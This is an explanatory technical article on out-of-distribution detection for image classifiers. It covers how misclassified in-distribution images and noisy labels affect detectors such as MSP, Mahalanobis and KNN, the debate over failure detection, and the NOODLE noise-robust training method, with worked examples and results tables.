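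These figures are medians over seven OOD sets, and the identity doesn't hold for medians. Suppose accuracy is 50% and there are three OOD sets, with an $A_{\text{correct}}$ of 90%, 80% and 70% and an $A_{\text{error}}$ of 40%, 70% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 60%, so the identity would give an overall AUROC of 70%. But the three overall AUROCs are 65%, 75% and 65%, with a median of 65%. The identity is exact for one classifier and one OOD set, and for the mean over several OOD sets.

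In the COOkeD experiments, when noisy labels cut the retrained ResNet-18's accuracy from 83.3% to 62.2%, MSP's AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. If $A_{\text{error}}$ was 50% in both cases, $A_{\text{correct}}$ must have fallen from about 90% to 85%. By this estimate, extra mistakes caused about eight of the 11.6 points lost, and worse scores for correctly classified images caused about three.

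With house numbers as the OOD images, however, AUROC stayed at about 81% even though accuracy fell by the same 21 points. With noisy labels, $A_{\text{error}}$ must have been at least 51%, a minimum reached only if every correctly classified image outscored every house number. If $A_{\text{correct}}$ was a more plausible 90%, $A_{\text{error}}$ was about 67%. So MSP can separate mistakes from some kinds of OOD image, and a median near 50% over many classifiers and OOD sets hides considerable variation.

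### Why MSP follows accuracy most closely

Among the 20 detectors, MSP had the strongest rank correlation between overall AUROC and accuracy, and MDSEnsemble, Mahalanobis and GRAM had the weakest. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues attribute the strong correlations to a high $A_{\text{correct}}$ and a low $A_{\text{error}}$, that is, to a wide gap between these two values in the identity.

The detector in the table above, at 93% and 50%, can rank above or below an invented one at 88% and 65%, depending on the classifier's accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the first has an AUROC of 90.9% and the second 86.9%. At 60% accuracy, the first has 75.8% and the second 78.8%. They tie at 75% accuracy. A benchmark with an accurate classifier would favour the first detector, though the second would be better for someone whose classifier is wrong 40% of the time.

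The gap is only part of the explanation, because $A_{\text{correct}}$ also varies. In their supplement, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also correlate accuracy with $A_{\text{correct}}$, and the correlation is strongest for OpenMax, second strongest for MSP and weakest for Mahalanobis. When accuracy falls, MSP thus tends to perform worse both because the classifier makes more mistakes and because the images it still gets right receive worse scores.

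A weak correlation with accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a detector is good. GradNorm, which uses gradients of the final layer, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant pattern from the features before computing an energy score, both have weaker correlations than ViM, but they are the two worst detectors in the table of best results. If a detector already does poorly on correctly classified images, its performance has little room to drop when the classifier gets more of them wrong.

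The performance of Mahalanobis, GRAM and MDSEnsemble also varies a lot between architectures. This variation weakens the correlation whatever the size of the gap, since a less accurate ResNet-18 can easily outperform a more accurate transformer. Their low correlations are therefore only partly due to better handling of ID errors.

Label noise made AUROC harder to predict from accuracy for every detector except KNN and relative Mahalanobis. One reason is that different kinds of wrong labels can produce the same accuracy but different AUROCs. For example, uniform noise harms detection more than human noise at similar accuracy, so, by the identity, it must lower $A_{\text{correct}}$, $A_{\text{error}}$ or both.

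### Two kinds of uncertainty

A low MSP indicates uncertainty about which class an image belongs to. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call this label uncertainty and distinguish it from OOD uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the image belongs to any of the classes. Detectors that use logits or probabilities rely on the assumption that label uncertainty indicates OOD uncertainty.

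The assumption fails in two ways. An ID image can have high label uncertainty, as when a cat in a photograph resembles a dog. An OOD image can also have low label uncertainty if it shares the features that separate one training class from the others. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier of cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog as a truck.

ID errors are often of the first kind. Suppose the toy classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 3.0 for cat, 3.4 for dog and −1 for truck. It wrongly predicts "dog" with a probability of 59%. If it gives a photograph of a fox logits of 2.6, 3.0 and −0.5, it also predicts "dog" with a probability of 59%. The two images have almost the same MSP, even though the cat has two plausible labels and the fox has none.

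A score like this is better suited to finding mistakes among ID images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how well each detector separated correct from incorrect ID predictions and how well it separated ID from OOD images. Twelve detectors, including MSP, the maximum logit and energy, were consistently better at finding mistakes. Only GRAM, Mahalanobis and MDSEnsemble were better at OOD detection, and these are three of the four detectors that handled ID errors best.

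### An independent check

The same confusion occurs with ordinary training labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector called AbeT, which adds a small layer that computes a temperature for each image. This layer is trained with the classifier, so AbeT isn't purely post-hoc. A higher temperature makes a prediction less confident, which reduces the loss on images that the classifier gets wrong. The OOD score is an energy score computed from the logits divided by the temperature.

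In an appendix, LeVine and colleagues report FPR95 separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. They used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over four OOD sets: textures, house numbers and two collections of scenes. For the four detectors they compare, the results were:

| ID images in the test | FPR95 of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 36.9%, 15.6%, 16.0%, 11.0% |
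| Misclassified | 85.2%, 42.7%, 77.1%, 38.8% |

A detector that guesses at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so two of the four were close to guessing on the misclassified images. Two detectors had almost the same FPR95 on correctly classified images, 15.6% and 16.0%, so a test on a nearly perfect classifier would show little difference between them. On misclassified images, their FPR95 was 42.7% and 77.1%.

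FPR95 for all ID images isn't the weighted average of the two groups' values, because each group has its own threshold. When the groups are combined, the threshold lies between the two separate thresholds, so FPR95 also lies between the two separate values. It moves towards the higher value as the share of misclassified images grows.

LeVine and colleagues conclude that the failures of all the detectors they tested were concentrated on misclassified ID images. They used only one small network and one ID dataset, but their results agree with those of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who used a different measure and mostly different OOD images.

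ID errors may be confused with OOD images because both lie in the same parts of feature space. An earlier version of the paper includes a two-dimensional map of the features, made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The OOD scenes lie near the centre of the map, where ID errors are also more common than elsewhere. The paper describes this as "intuition (but not proof)". Such maps also distort distances, so the overlap could be smaller in the original features.

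AbeT itself provides more direct evidence, because it seems to need enough mistakes during training to work. With handwritten digits as ID data and textures as OOD data, AUROC was 95.5% after three passes through the training data, when the network classified 88.3% of its training images correctly. After eight passes, training accuracy was 98.2% and AUROC had fallen to 7.9%, meaning that textures almost always scored higher than digits. LeVine and colleagues explain that AbeT learns to give low scores to ID errors and then gives similar scores to OOD images.

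The experiment can't prove this explanation, since the length of training changed along with the number of mistakes. AUROC was also poor (37.3%) after the first pass, when about half of the training images were still misclassified. The breakdown applies to AbeT's learned temperature, so it doesn't mean that ordinary post-hoc detectors need a classifier that makes mistakes.

### What distance can add

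A mistake and an unfamiliar image can have the same class probabilities but lie far apart in feature space. Imagine a network with two features and two classes. Cats cluster around −2 on the first feature and dogs around +2. Both classes cluster around 0 on the second feature, and the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. If cats and dogs are equally common, only the first feature helps to tell them apart, and the ideal classifier ignores the second:

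| Image | First feature | Second feature | Probability of "dog" | Mahalanobis distance, squared | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 2 | 0 | 99.97% | 0 | −0.8 |
| Cat mistaken for a dog | 0.2 | 0 | 69% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.2 | 5 | 69% | 28.2 | 3.2 |

A larger distance here means a less familiar image, the reverse of an OOD score. MSP is 69% for both the misclassified cat and the unfamiliar object, but plain Mahalanobis distance separates them easily because it also measures how unusual the second feature is. The cat has crossed the boundary between the two classes, but it is still in a region where cats and dogs occur.

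The nearest class mean does not depend on which class the classifier predicts. This fits Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' explanation of why distance-based detectors perform better.

The last column of the table suggests why relative Mahalanobis lacks this advantage. It subtracts the squared distance to the mean of all training images, measured in units of their overall scatter. In the example, the second feature contributes 25 to both distances and cancels out. The score then depends only on the feature that separates cats from dogs, much as the class probabilities do. This may be why relative Mahalanobis, although feature-based, had the second-strongest correlation with accuracy, just behind MSP.

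KNN is another exception, with a median $A_{\text{error}}$ of no more than 55%. Its score is lower where training images are sparse, and the region between two clusters is usually sparser than their centres. In the two-feature example, the density of training images around the misclassified cat is less than a third of that around a typical dog. KNN can therefore give a misclassified image a low score without using the classifier's prediction. Its good overall results must come mostly from images that the classifier gets right.

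Distance can help only if the network has learned features on which unfamiliar images differ from the training images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the OOD class. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for the two animals largely overlapped.

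Li and colleagues also tested the features of larger networks. For four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, using examples of both. It still couldn't clearly separate the harder OOD images from the ID ones. They treat the remaining error as a limit for every feature-based detector, but it is a limit only for linear rules, and a more flexible rule might do better.

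Even when a network has useful features, irrelevant ones can mask their effect on an ordinary distance. A real network has hundreds of features, and an unfamiliar image may be unusual in only a few combinations of them. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from only the most useful combinations, using OOD images to choose how many, and AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the best combinations for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a user who doesn't know what the OOD images will be can't make this choice in advance.

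### How wrong labels reach the features

Wrong labels also distort the features. As the network learns to call some cats "dog", the clusters become wider and less distinct, so unusual positions in feature space stand out less. In the two-feature example, suppose wrong labels double the standard deviation of the second feature and change nothing else. The unfamiliar object's squared distance then falls from 28.2 to 9.5, while the misclassified cat's stays at 3.2.

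The results of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how limited the protection is. This table gives the loss in best AUROC, in points, when annotators' labels with an error rate of 40% replace clean ones:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, fine classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| GRAM | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| ViM | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| MDSEnsemble | 9.6 | 7.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the four detectors that handle ID errors best all lost less AUROC than MSP. On CIFAR-10, three of them lost slightly more, but they started higher and mostly stayed ahead. If the larger number of mistakes were their only problem, their narrower gap between $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{error}}$ should have given them smaller losses than MSP. Wrong labels probably also distorted the features, though differences in the best of 18 classifiers are partly due to chance.

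Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the AUROC of GRAM and MDSEnsemble varied least with classifier accuracy, perhaps because both also use early layers. But the comparison includes architectures on which these detectors did poorly at every level of accuracy, so some of this stability is of little use.

The advantage of distance shrinks further when unfamiliar images closely resemble the training data. In tests with pre-trained ResNet-50s on bird species and aircraft models, all 20 detectors were poor at separating ID errors from OOD images. Adding uniform label noise moved $A_{\text{error}}$ even closer to 50%. An unfamiliar bird species differs from the familiar ones in the same kinds of detail that the classifier uses to tell species apart, so distance may barely separate them once wrong labels have blurred those details.

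## Whether rejecting a mistake should count against a detector

Suppose an animal classifier mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, and a detector rejects the photograph. If the detector's purpose is to stop wrong predictions, the rejection is correct. But the standard evaluation counts the rejection as an error, because cat is a training class and the detector is supposed to accept every cat. In 2022, three groups of researchers objected to this and wanted to judge detectors by failure detection, which means flagging any input the classifier gets wrong, whether the input is ID or OOD.

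The choice of definition matters little when the classifier is accurate. Out of 1,000 ID images, 50 are treated differently under the two definitions if the classifier's accuracy is 95%, compared with 400 if it is 60%.

### One threshold, two definitions of success

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 ID images and 200 OOD images, the classifier gets 600 of the ID images right and 400 wrong. A detector's threshold accepts 540 of the correctly classified images, 160 of the misclassified ID images and 80 of the OOD images. It accepts 40% of both the misclassified ID images and the OOD images, in line with the finding that MSP typically can't distinguish between the two.

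Under the OOD definition, the detector is right to accept 700 ID images and reject 120 OOD images. Under the failure definition, it is right to accept 540 images and reject 360, of which 240 are misclassified ID images and 120 are OOD images. The definitions differ most on the 420 images the detector rejects. Of these rejections, 29% are right under the OOD definition and 86% under the failure definition.

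Here is the same detector next to three extreme cases. The fourth column leaves the ID errors out of the test altogether:

| Detector | Right decisions, OOD definition (of 1,200) | Right decisions, failure definition (of 1,200) | Right decisions without ID errors (of 800) | Wrong predictions among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 820 | 900 | 660 | 31% |
| None, accept everything | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 50% |
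| Perfect OOD detector | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 40% |
| Perfect failure detector | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 0% |

The perfect OOD detector accepts a larger proportion of wrong predictions than the mediocre detector in the top row. The perfect failure detector scores badly under the OOD definition, which counts 400 of its 600 rejections as false alarms. Leaving out the ID errors gives both perfect detectors a perfect score, even though the OOD detector accepts 400 wrong predictions.

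### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and call every other input out of model scope. Retraining the classifier therefore changes which inputs a detector should reject. They regard OOD detection as an unnecessary stand-in for detecting out-of-scope inputs, since anyone with a labelled test set can check the predictions directly.

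Their definition also removes the need to decide where the training distribution ends. As they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is not obvious when a brightened image of a cat becomes OOD, but one can check at every step whether the classifier still predicts "cat".

To find the best that OOD detection could achieve, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels as its output. They tested it with two classifiers and three sets of new classes for each of three ID datasets, 18 combinations in all. In the median combination, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's wrong predictions.

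That figure depends on the mix of test images as well as on the classifier. A perfect OOD detector misses every ID error and catches every OOD image, so the share it misses is

$$\frac{\text{ID errors}}{\text{ID errors} + \text{OOD images}}$$

With equal numbers of ID and OOD images and an accuracy of 92%, misclassified ID images make up 7.4% of all images that are either misclassified or OOD. In the worked example, where the classifier is less accurate and OOD images are rarer, they make up 67%. The 7.4% figure therefore understates the problem for a poor classifier that is given mostly ID images.

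Guérin and colleagues also compared six detectors under both definitions and got different rankings. Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features fall outside the range of the training features, caught the largest share of wrong predictions but not the largest share of OOD inputs. However, in two thirds of the test combinations, the OOD inputs were altered images of familiar classes, such as blurred or adversarial ones. These counted as OOD even when the classifier got them right, so ID errors alone may not explain the different rankings.

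If a detector should reject the images that the classifier gets wrong, its stored examples of normal images shouldn't include any of them. With the misclassified training images removed before setup, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of wrong predictions, up from 75%, and its precision stayed at about 68%. There was little to remove, since the ResNet-34 classifier misclassified only 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A classifier trained on noisy labels may disagree with far more of its training labels, though in some cases the label will be wrong and the prediction right.

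### How MSP fares when mistakes count

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors on a wider range of failures: ordinary ID errors, familiar classes in corrupted or unfamiliar forms, and new classes. It scores them by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the share of wrong predictions among the accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, whereas a measure of ranking alone can improve when the classifier gets worse, if its mistakes are easy to spot.

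For the tests with new classes, they removed the ID errors, as in the fourth column of the example. They argue that the standard protocol rewards a detector for accepting these errors, but that penalising it for accepting them would draw attention away from the new classes.

These are some of their results for CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet:

| Test images | AURC, MSP | AURC, Mahalanobis |
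|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New kinds of object within familiar broad classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Across all of Jaeger and colleagues' datasets, MSP or a version of it averaged over several dropout runs was best or close to best on everything except new classes. They conclude that methods from OOD research have an advantage only when the new classes are very different from the familiar ones. The table doesn't fit that conclusion well, because Mahalanobis beats MSP on CIFAR-10, which they class as near-OOD, and loses on house numbers, which they class as far-OOD. Its lead on Tiny ImageNet is also hard to interpret, since the transformer had already seen those classes in pre-training.

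Rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so those images get the same score. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions from 85.9% to 94.9%. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the problem.

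Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, show how much the ID errors alone can change a comparison. They ran MSP and GradNorm on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with four OOD datasets. With all ID images in the test, MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's. With only the correctly classified ones, it was 16.6 points better. MSP gives many ID errors low scores, which pushes the threshold down and lets in more OOD images. A detector that gives the errors higher scores avoids this penalty. (The four OOD sets include Places and Textures, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many ID objects, so the exact sizes of the gaps are doubtful.)

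Zhu, Chen and colleagues then went further and counted every accepted mistake against the detector. They set each threshold to accept 99% or 95% of the correctly classified training images. They measured the share of wrong decisions on eight test sets, four with new classes and four with familiar classes, and averaged the results. Swin-B in this table is a vision transformer:

| Detector | ResNet-50, 99% threshold | ResNet-50, 95% threshold | Swin-B, 99% threshold | Swin-B, 95% threshold |
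|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 31.6% | 22.1% | 25.9% | 23.1% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 25.0% | 32.4% | 28.8% |
| ReAct | 34.8% | 20.9% | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| ViM | 46.7% | 29.2% | 25.7% | 21.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.1% | 62.1% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| KNN | 69.2% | 63.5% | 29.9% | 22.9% |

They conclude from tests on 45 classifiers that no detector consistently beats MSP by a significant margin. Other detectors can still be better choices for particular networks. For example, ViM, Mahalanobis and KNN all beat MSP on Swin-B at the 95% threshold.

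None of these detectors does much against ID errors on ordinary ImageNet test images. Accepting every image would give an error rate of about 24% with the ResNet-50. MSP at the 99% threshold lowers this to 18.8%, while KNN raises it to 25.8%, which is slightly worse than using no detector.

These figures assume the dataset's labels are correct. A wrong test label doesn't affect an ordinary OOD evaluation, but in failure detection it can make a correct prediction count as a mistake, which penalises the detector for accepting it. Anyone who doubts their training labels may well doubt their test labels too, which gives the OOD definition a practical advantage.

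### Whether OOD detectors find mistakes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested whether detectors designed for OOD images also help to find mistakes among ID images. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions. The first figure in each cell is for CIFAR-10 and the second for CIFAR-100:

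| Detector | ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1% / 84.9% | 93.1% / 88.5% | 93.1% / 86.2% |
| Maximum logit | 85.0% / 77.7% | 90.6% / 85.6% | 89.6% / 79.1% |
| Energy | 84.7% / 76.8% | 90.5% / 85.1% | 89.2% / 78.0% |
| ReAct | 79.9% / 74.9% | 92.2% / 85.4% | 89.9% / 68.1% |
| ODIN | 79.5% / 69.0% | 74.7% / 81.0% | 82.0% / 75.7% |

All four alternatives did worse than MSP in every case, and the same pattern held for two ImageNet classifiers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that energy and the maximum logit are better at finding mistakes than at OOD detection. Their finding is compatible with this result because they compared each detector across two tasks, while this table compares several detectors on one task.

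Training methods can also improve OOD detection while making mistakes harder to detect. Label smoothing raised AUROC for OOD detection in the TinyImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues, but it lowered MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 90.1% to 81.4% on the ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. Some training methods may help with both tasks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose one that looks for network weights that can change slightly without making correct predictions wrong. They report that it improves the detection of mistakes and also does well on OOD benchmarks.

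They explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rule for each task. If rejecting an image costs $c$ and a wrong prediction costs 1, the best rule for ID images accepts an image when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c$$

The best rule for OOD detection instead accepts an image when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{ID})}{p(x \mid \text{OOD})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of ID images among all inputs. An image halfway between the cats and the dogs in feature space has a low class probability, so the rule for mistakes rejects it, even if many training images lie nearby. An image far out beyond the dogs can have a class probability close to 100%, but almost no ID images occur there, so the OOD rule rejects it.

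The table above omits feature-based detectors, but Shin and Kim (2026) report in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM also tend to do worse than MSP at finding mistakes. They argue that much of what a feature distance measures is how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, and that MSP already contains this information. In one of their experiments, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all training images improved AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP.

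They propose a detector, CANARY, that combines MSP with a distance measured after removing the main directions of variation in the features. Like Guérin and colleagues, they store only training images that the classifier gets right. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images of familiar classes, but the gains could be tiny. On two versions of the same vision transformer, the gains were 0.42 points for the version where MSP was worse and 0.08 points for the other.

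### Why the two kinds of rejection may need different responses

The main reply to the objection is that stopping a prediction is often only the first step. Suppose someone reviews the rejected photographs to improve the animal classifier. If many show foxes, the classifier may need a new class. If many show cats that it mistook for dogs, the reviewer should check the training labels for those two classes or collect more pictures of them. The reviewer can't tell which problem they have from a score that is low for both kinds of image. In the worked example, they would have to sort 240 ID errors, 120 OOD images and 60 correctly classified images by hand.

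*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) makes a similar distinction for recordings of brain activity. When the task was to judge whether a recording was normal, MSP separated ID from OOD recordings poorly but reflected how uncertain the classifier was. SITN, a detector based on a generative model, separated them extremely well. The paper recommends using both kinds of score and includes a decision diagram for combining them. Even a confident prediction should not be trusted if the recording is unlike anything in the training data.

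Li, Lu and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty from OOD uncertainty, which supports this reply. By their standard, a detector that rejects a misclassified ID input has measured label uncertainty when it should have measured OOD uncertainty, even if the rejection was useful.

This reply is a good reason to measure the two abilities separately, but a weak defence of most existing detectors. If a score can't tell ID errors from OOD images, treating all its rejections alike loses little information. The reply is also weaker when every rejection leads to the same response, such as passing the image to a doctor, because the failure definition then matches what the user wants.

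### Scoring both tasks together

If the response to both kinds of failure is the same, a single score can in principle cover them. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) is one attempt, in which the user sets the penalty for accepting an OOD input. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best score is a weighted sum of two quantities: the expected loss from a wrong prediction if the input is ID, and how much more likely the input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID one.

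Suppose that a wrong prediction on an ID image costs 1, accepting an OOD image also costs 1, rejecting an OOD image costs nothing, and rejecting an ID image costs $c$. Comparing the expected costs of the two decisions gives the rule to accept when

$$r(x) + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, g(x) \le c$$

Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong if the image is ID, and $g(x)$ is $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Suppose $c = 0.3$ and an image has $r = 0.1$ and $g = 0.5$. With 1,000 ID and 200 OOD images, the left side is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the best decision is to accept. If OOD images were as common as ID images, the left side would be 0.6, and the best decision would be to reject. The right balance between the two tasks depends on how common OOD images are, which users seldom know in advance.

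Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, keep the two scores separate and give each its own threshold. The system accepts an image only if an OOD score and a confidence score such as MSP both pass. Their measure DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", uses the failure definition. It combines precision, the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly classified, with recall, the number of such images divided by all ID images:

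$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct ID images accepted}}{\text{all images accepted} + \text{all ID images}}$$

DS-F1 is the highest value of this formula over all pairs of thresholds. At the threshold in the worked example, the formula gives 61%, compared with 60% for the perfect OOD detector. The perfect failure detector gets only 75%, because the 400 ID errors still count in the denominator. A low DS-F1 can therefore reflect a poor classifier instead of a poor detector.

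A comparison of two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 shows why a joint measure can be useful. Training with CutMix made the classifier slightly more accurate and improved KLM's detection of handwritten digits as OOD images. But it made MSP worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. The network with ordinary training was better when judged on both tasks together.

On the OpenOOD benchmark, Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding an OOD score to MSP helped noticeably with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones. Some improvement in DS-F1 comes from how the measure is calculated. The search over pairs of thresholds includes the option of ignoring one score, so using two scores can never do worse than using either one alone. The search also uses the test images, including the OOD ones, whereas a user has to choose both thresholds before knowing what the unfamiliar images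 will be.

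## Correcting for wrong labels during training: the NOODLE method

NOODLE (Noise-robust Out-Of-Distribution Learning) changes the training rather than the score, because a different score can't restore features that wrong labels have distorted. Al Azad and Ibrahim propose it in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* to address the failures that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues documented. In the paper's experiments, detectors mistake fewer OOD images for in-distribution ones after NOODLE than after ordinary training, with both clean and noisy labels. With uniform noise, though, most of the improvement comes from the corrected loss, an older technique that NOODLE includes.

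The main convenience of post-hoc detection is that it works on a finished classifier and doesn't change its predictions. NOODLE gives this up because it trains the network from scratch on the training images and their noisy labels, so someone who has downloaded a classifier without its training set can't use it. Retraining also changes the predictions, usually for the better. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the human labels wrong, NOODLE's accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training.

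### A loss that allows for wrong labels

The ordinary training loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the image's label. Suppose the toy classifier is given a photograph of a cat and assigns 97% to cat, 2% to dog and 1% to truck, but the training label is "dog". The loss is −log 0.02, or 3.9.

A corrected loss takes into account how often images of each class receive each label. Let $T_{jk}$ be the share of images of class $j$ that carry the label $k$. The probability of seeing the label $k$ on an image is then

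$$q_k = \sum_j T_{jk}\,p_j$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of $q_k$ for the label the image actually has. In the class-conditional half of the invented training set, 27% of cats carry the label "dog". The probability of a "dog" label on this photograph is therefore 0.97 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.72 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.277, and the loss drops from 3.9 to 1.3. Averaged over all cats, the ordinary loss is lowest when the classifier answers 72% cat, 27% dog and 1% truck. The corrected loss is lowest when it answers 100% cat.

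Nobody knows the table $T$ in advance, so training estimates it together with the network, starting from a table with no confusions. The labels alone don't determine $T$. A classifier that gives cats probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%, paired with a no-confusion table, fits the cats' labels exactly as well as a classifier that always gives one class 100%, paired with the true table. Al Azad and Ibrahim call the table-based correction CM, and they also test VolMinNet, which adds a term favouring tables with more confusion.

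The alternative is a noise-tolerant loss, which needs no table. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) and generalized cross-entropy (GCE) are hybrids of ordinary cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. If the network assigns probability $p$ to the given label, the absolute error summed over the classes is $2(1-p)$. This sum can't exceed 2, even when $p$ is close to 0, so one wrong label has less influence on training than it would under ordinary cross-entropy.

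### Splitting the features

Al Azad and Ibrahim argue that loss correction repairs the predictions more than the features, while KNN and Mahalanobis depend on the features. Their second step therefore works directly on the features. If every image's feature vector equaled its class mean, ten classes would give only ten different vectors, which would fit into a ten-dimensional subspace of a feature space with hundreds of dimensions. Wrong labels blur the clusters and spread the features beyond such a subspace.

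For each batch of images, NOODLE does the following:

1. It scales the feature vectors to length 1 and writes them as the columns of a matrix $H$.
2. It starts with $K$ random directions, where $K$ is the number of classes, or of broad classes if there are very many.
3. It multiplies these directions by $HH^\top$, makes them perpendicular again and repeats. They turn towards the $K$ directions that capture most of the batch, and become the columns of a matrix $Q$.
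4. It splits every feature vector into a low-rank part, $QQ^\top h(x)$, which lies in the subspace, and a residual, $h(x) - QQ^\top h(x)$, which is whatever remains.

Suppose there are three features, $K=2$, and $Q$ covers the first two. An image with features (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) then has the low-rank part (0.64, 0.48, 0) and the residual (0, 0, 0.6). Al Azad and Ibrahim call these parts "ID" and "OOD", but NOODLE trains on no OOD images, so every residual in training comes from an image of a familiar class.

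The joint objective adds the lengths of the residuals to the corrected loss. In the version with an estimated table it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_n \log\Big(\sum_j T_{j\hat{y}_n}\,p_j(x_n)\Big) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert h(x_n) - QQ^\top h(x_n) \rVert$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ is the label of image $n$, which may be wrong. The first term fits the classifier and the table to the labels. The second draws the features into a common subspace, and $\lambda$ sets its weight, which Al Azad and Ibrahim tuned between 0.0001 and 0.1. Because the penalty adds up plain lengths instead of squares, it pushes most residuals towards zero but tolerates a few long ones. The network can't evade it by shrinking all its features, since they have length 1 before the split.

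The penalty can't detect wrong labels. If the network memorises a cat mislabelled "dog" and moves its features into the middle of the dog features, the residual is as small as for a real dog, so only the corrected loss can keep the cat's features with those of other cats.

For scoring, NOODLE stores the low-rank part of every training image's features, rescaled to length 1. KNN then compares these stored vectors with the full feature vector of a new image, so the new image's residual increases its distance from them and makes it look more out-of-distribution. If all the stored vectors lie in the plane of the first two features, the image at (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) is at least 0.63 away from each of them, even if its low-rank part points in exactly the same direction. An image with no residual could be at distance zero. Mahalanobis distance is the other option for the score.

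### Most of the gain on uniform noise comes from the loss

Al Azad and Ibrahim trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network with about 100 layers, on CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise. They tested it on house numbers, greyscale pictures of clothing, textures and three collections of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365), all of which are far-OOD.

They also tried two established methods of noise-robust training. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, each of which picks out images with a low loss, and therefore probably a correct label, for the other to learn from. DivideMix also looks for low-loss images, and treats the rest as if they had no labels. The first four rows of this table use KNN as the detector, and all figures are average FPR95:

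| Training | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.8% | 36.4% | 49.7% |
| CM (corrected loss alone) | 18.5% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
| Co-teaching | 75.8% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| DivideMix | 56.2% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| NOODLE | 13.3% | 19.6% | 27.3% |

Replacing the ordinary loss with CM lowers FPR95 by 15, 12 and 18 points at the three noise rates, and going from CM to NOODLE lowers it by another 5, 4 and 4 points. CM, which does not decompose the features, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement at the two lower noise rates and four fifths at the highest. With 10% wrong labels, CM did slightly better than ordinary training on clean labels, which had an FPR95 of 21.1%.

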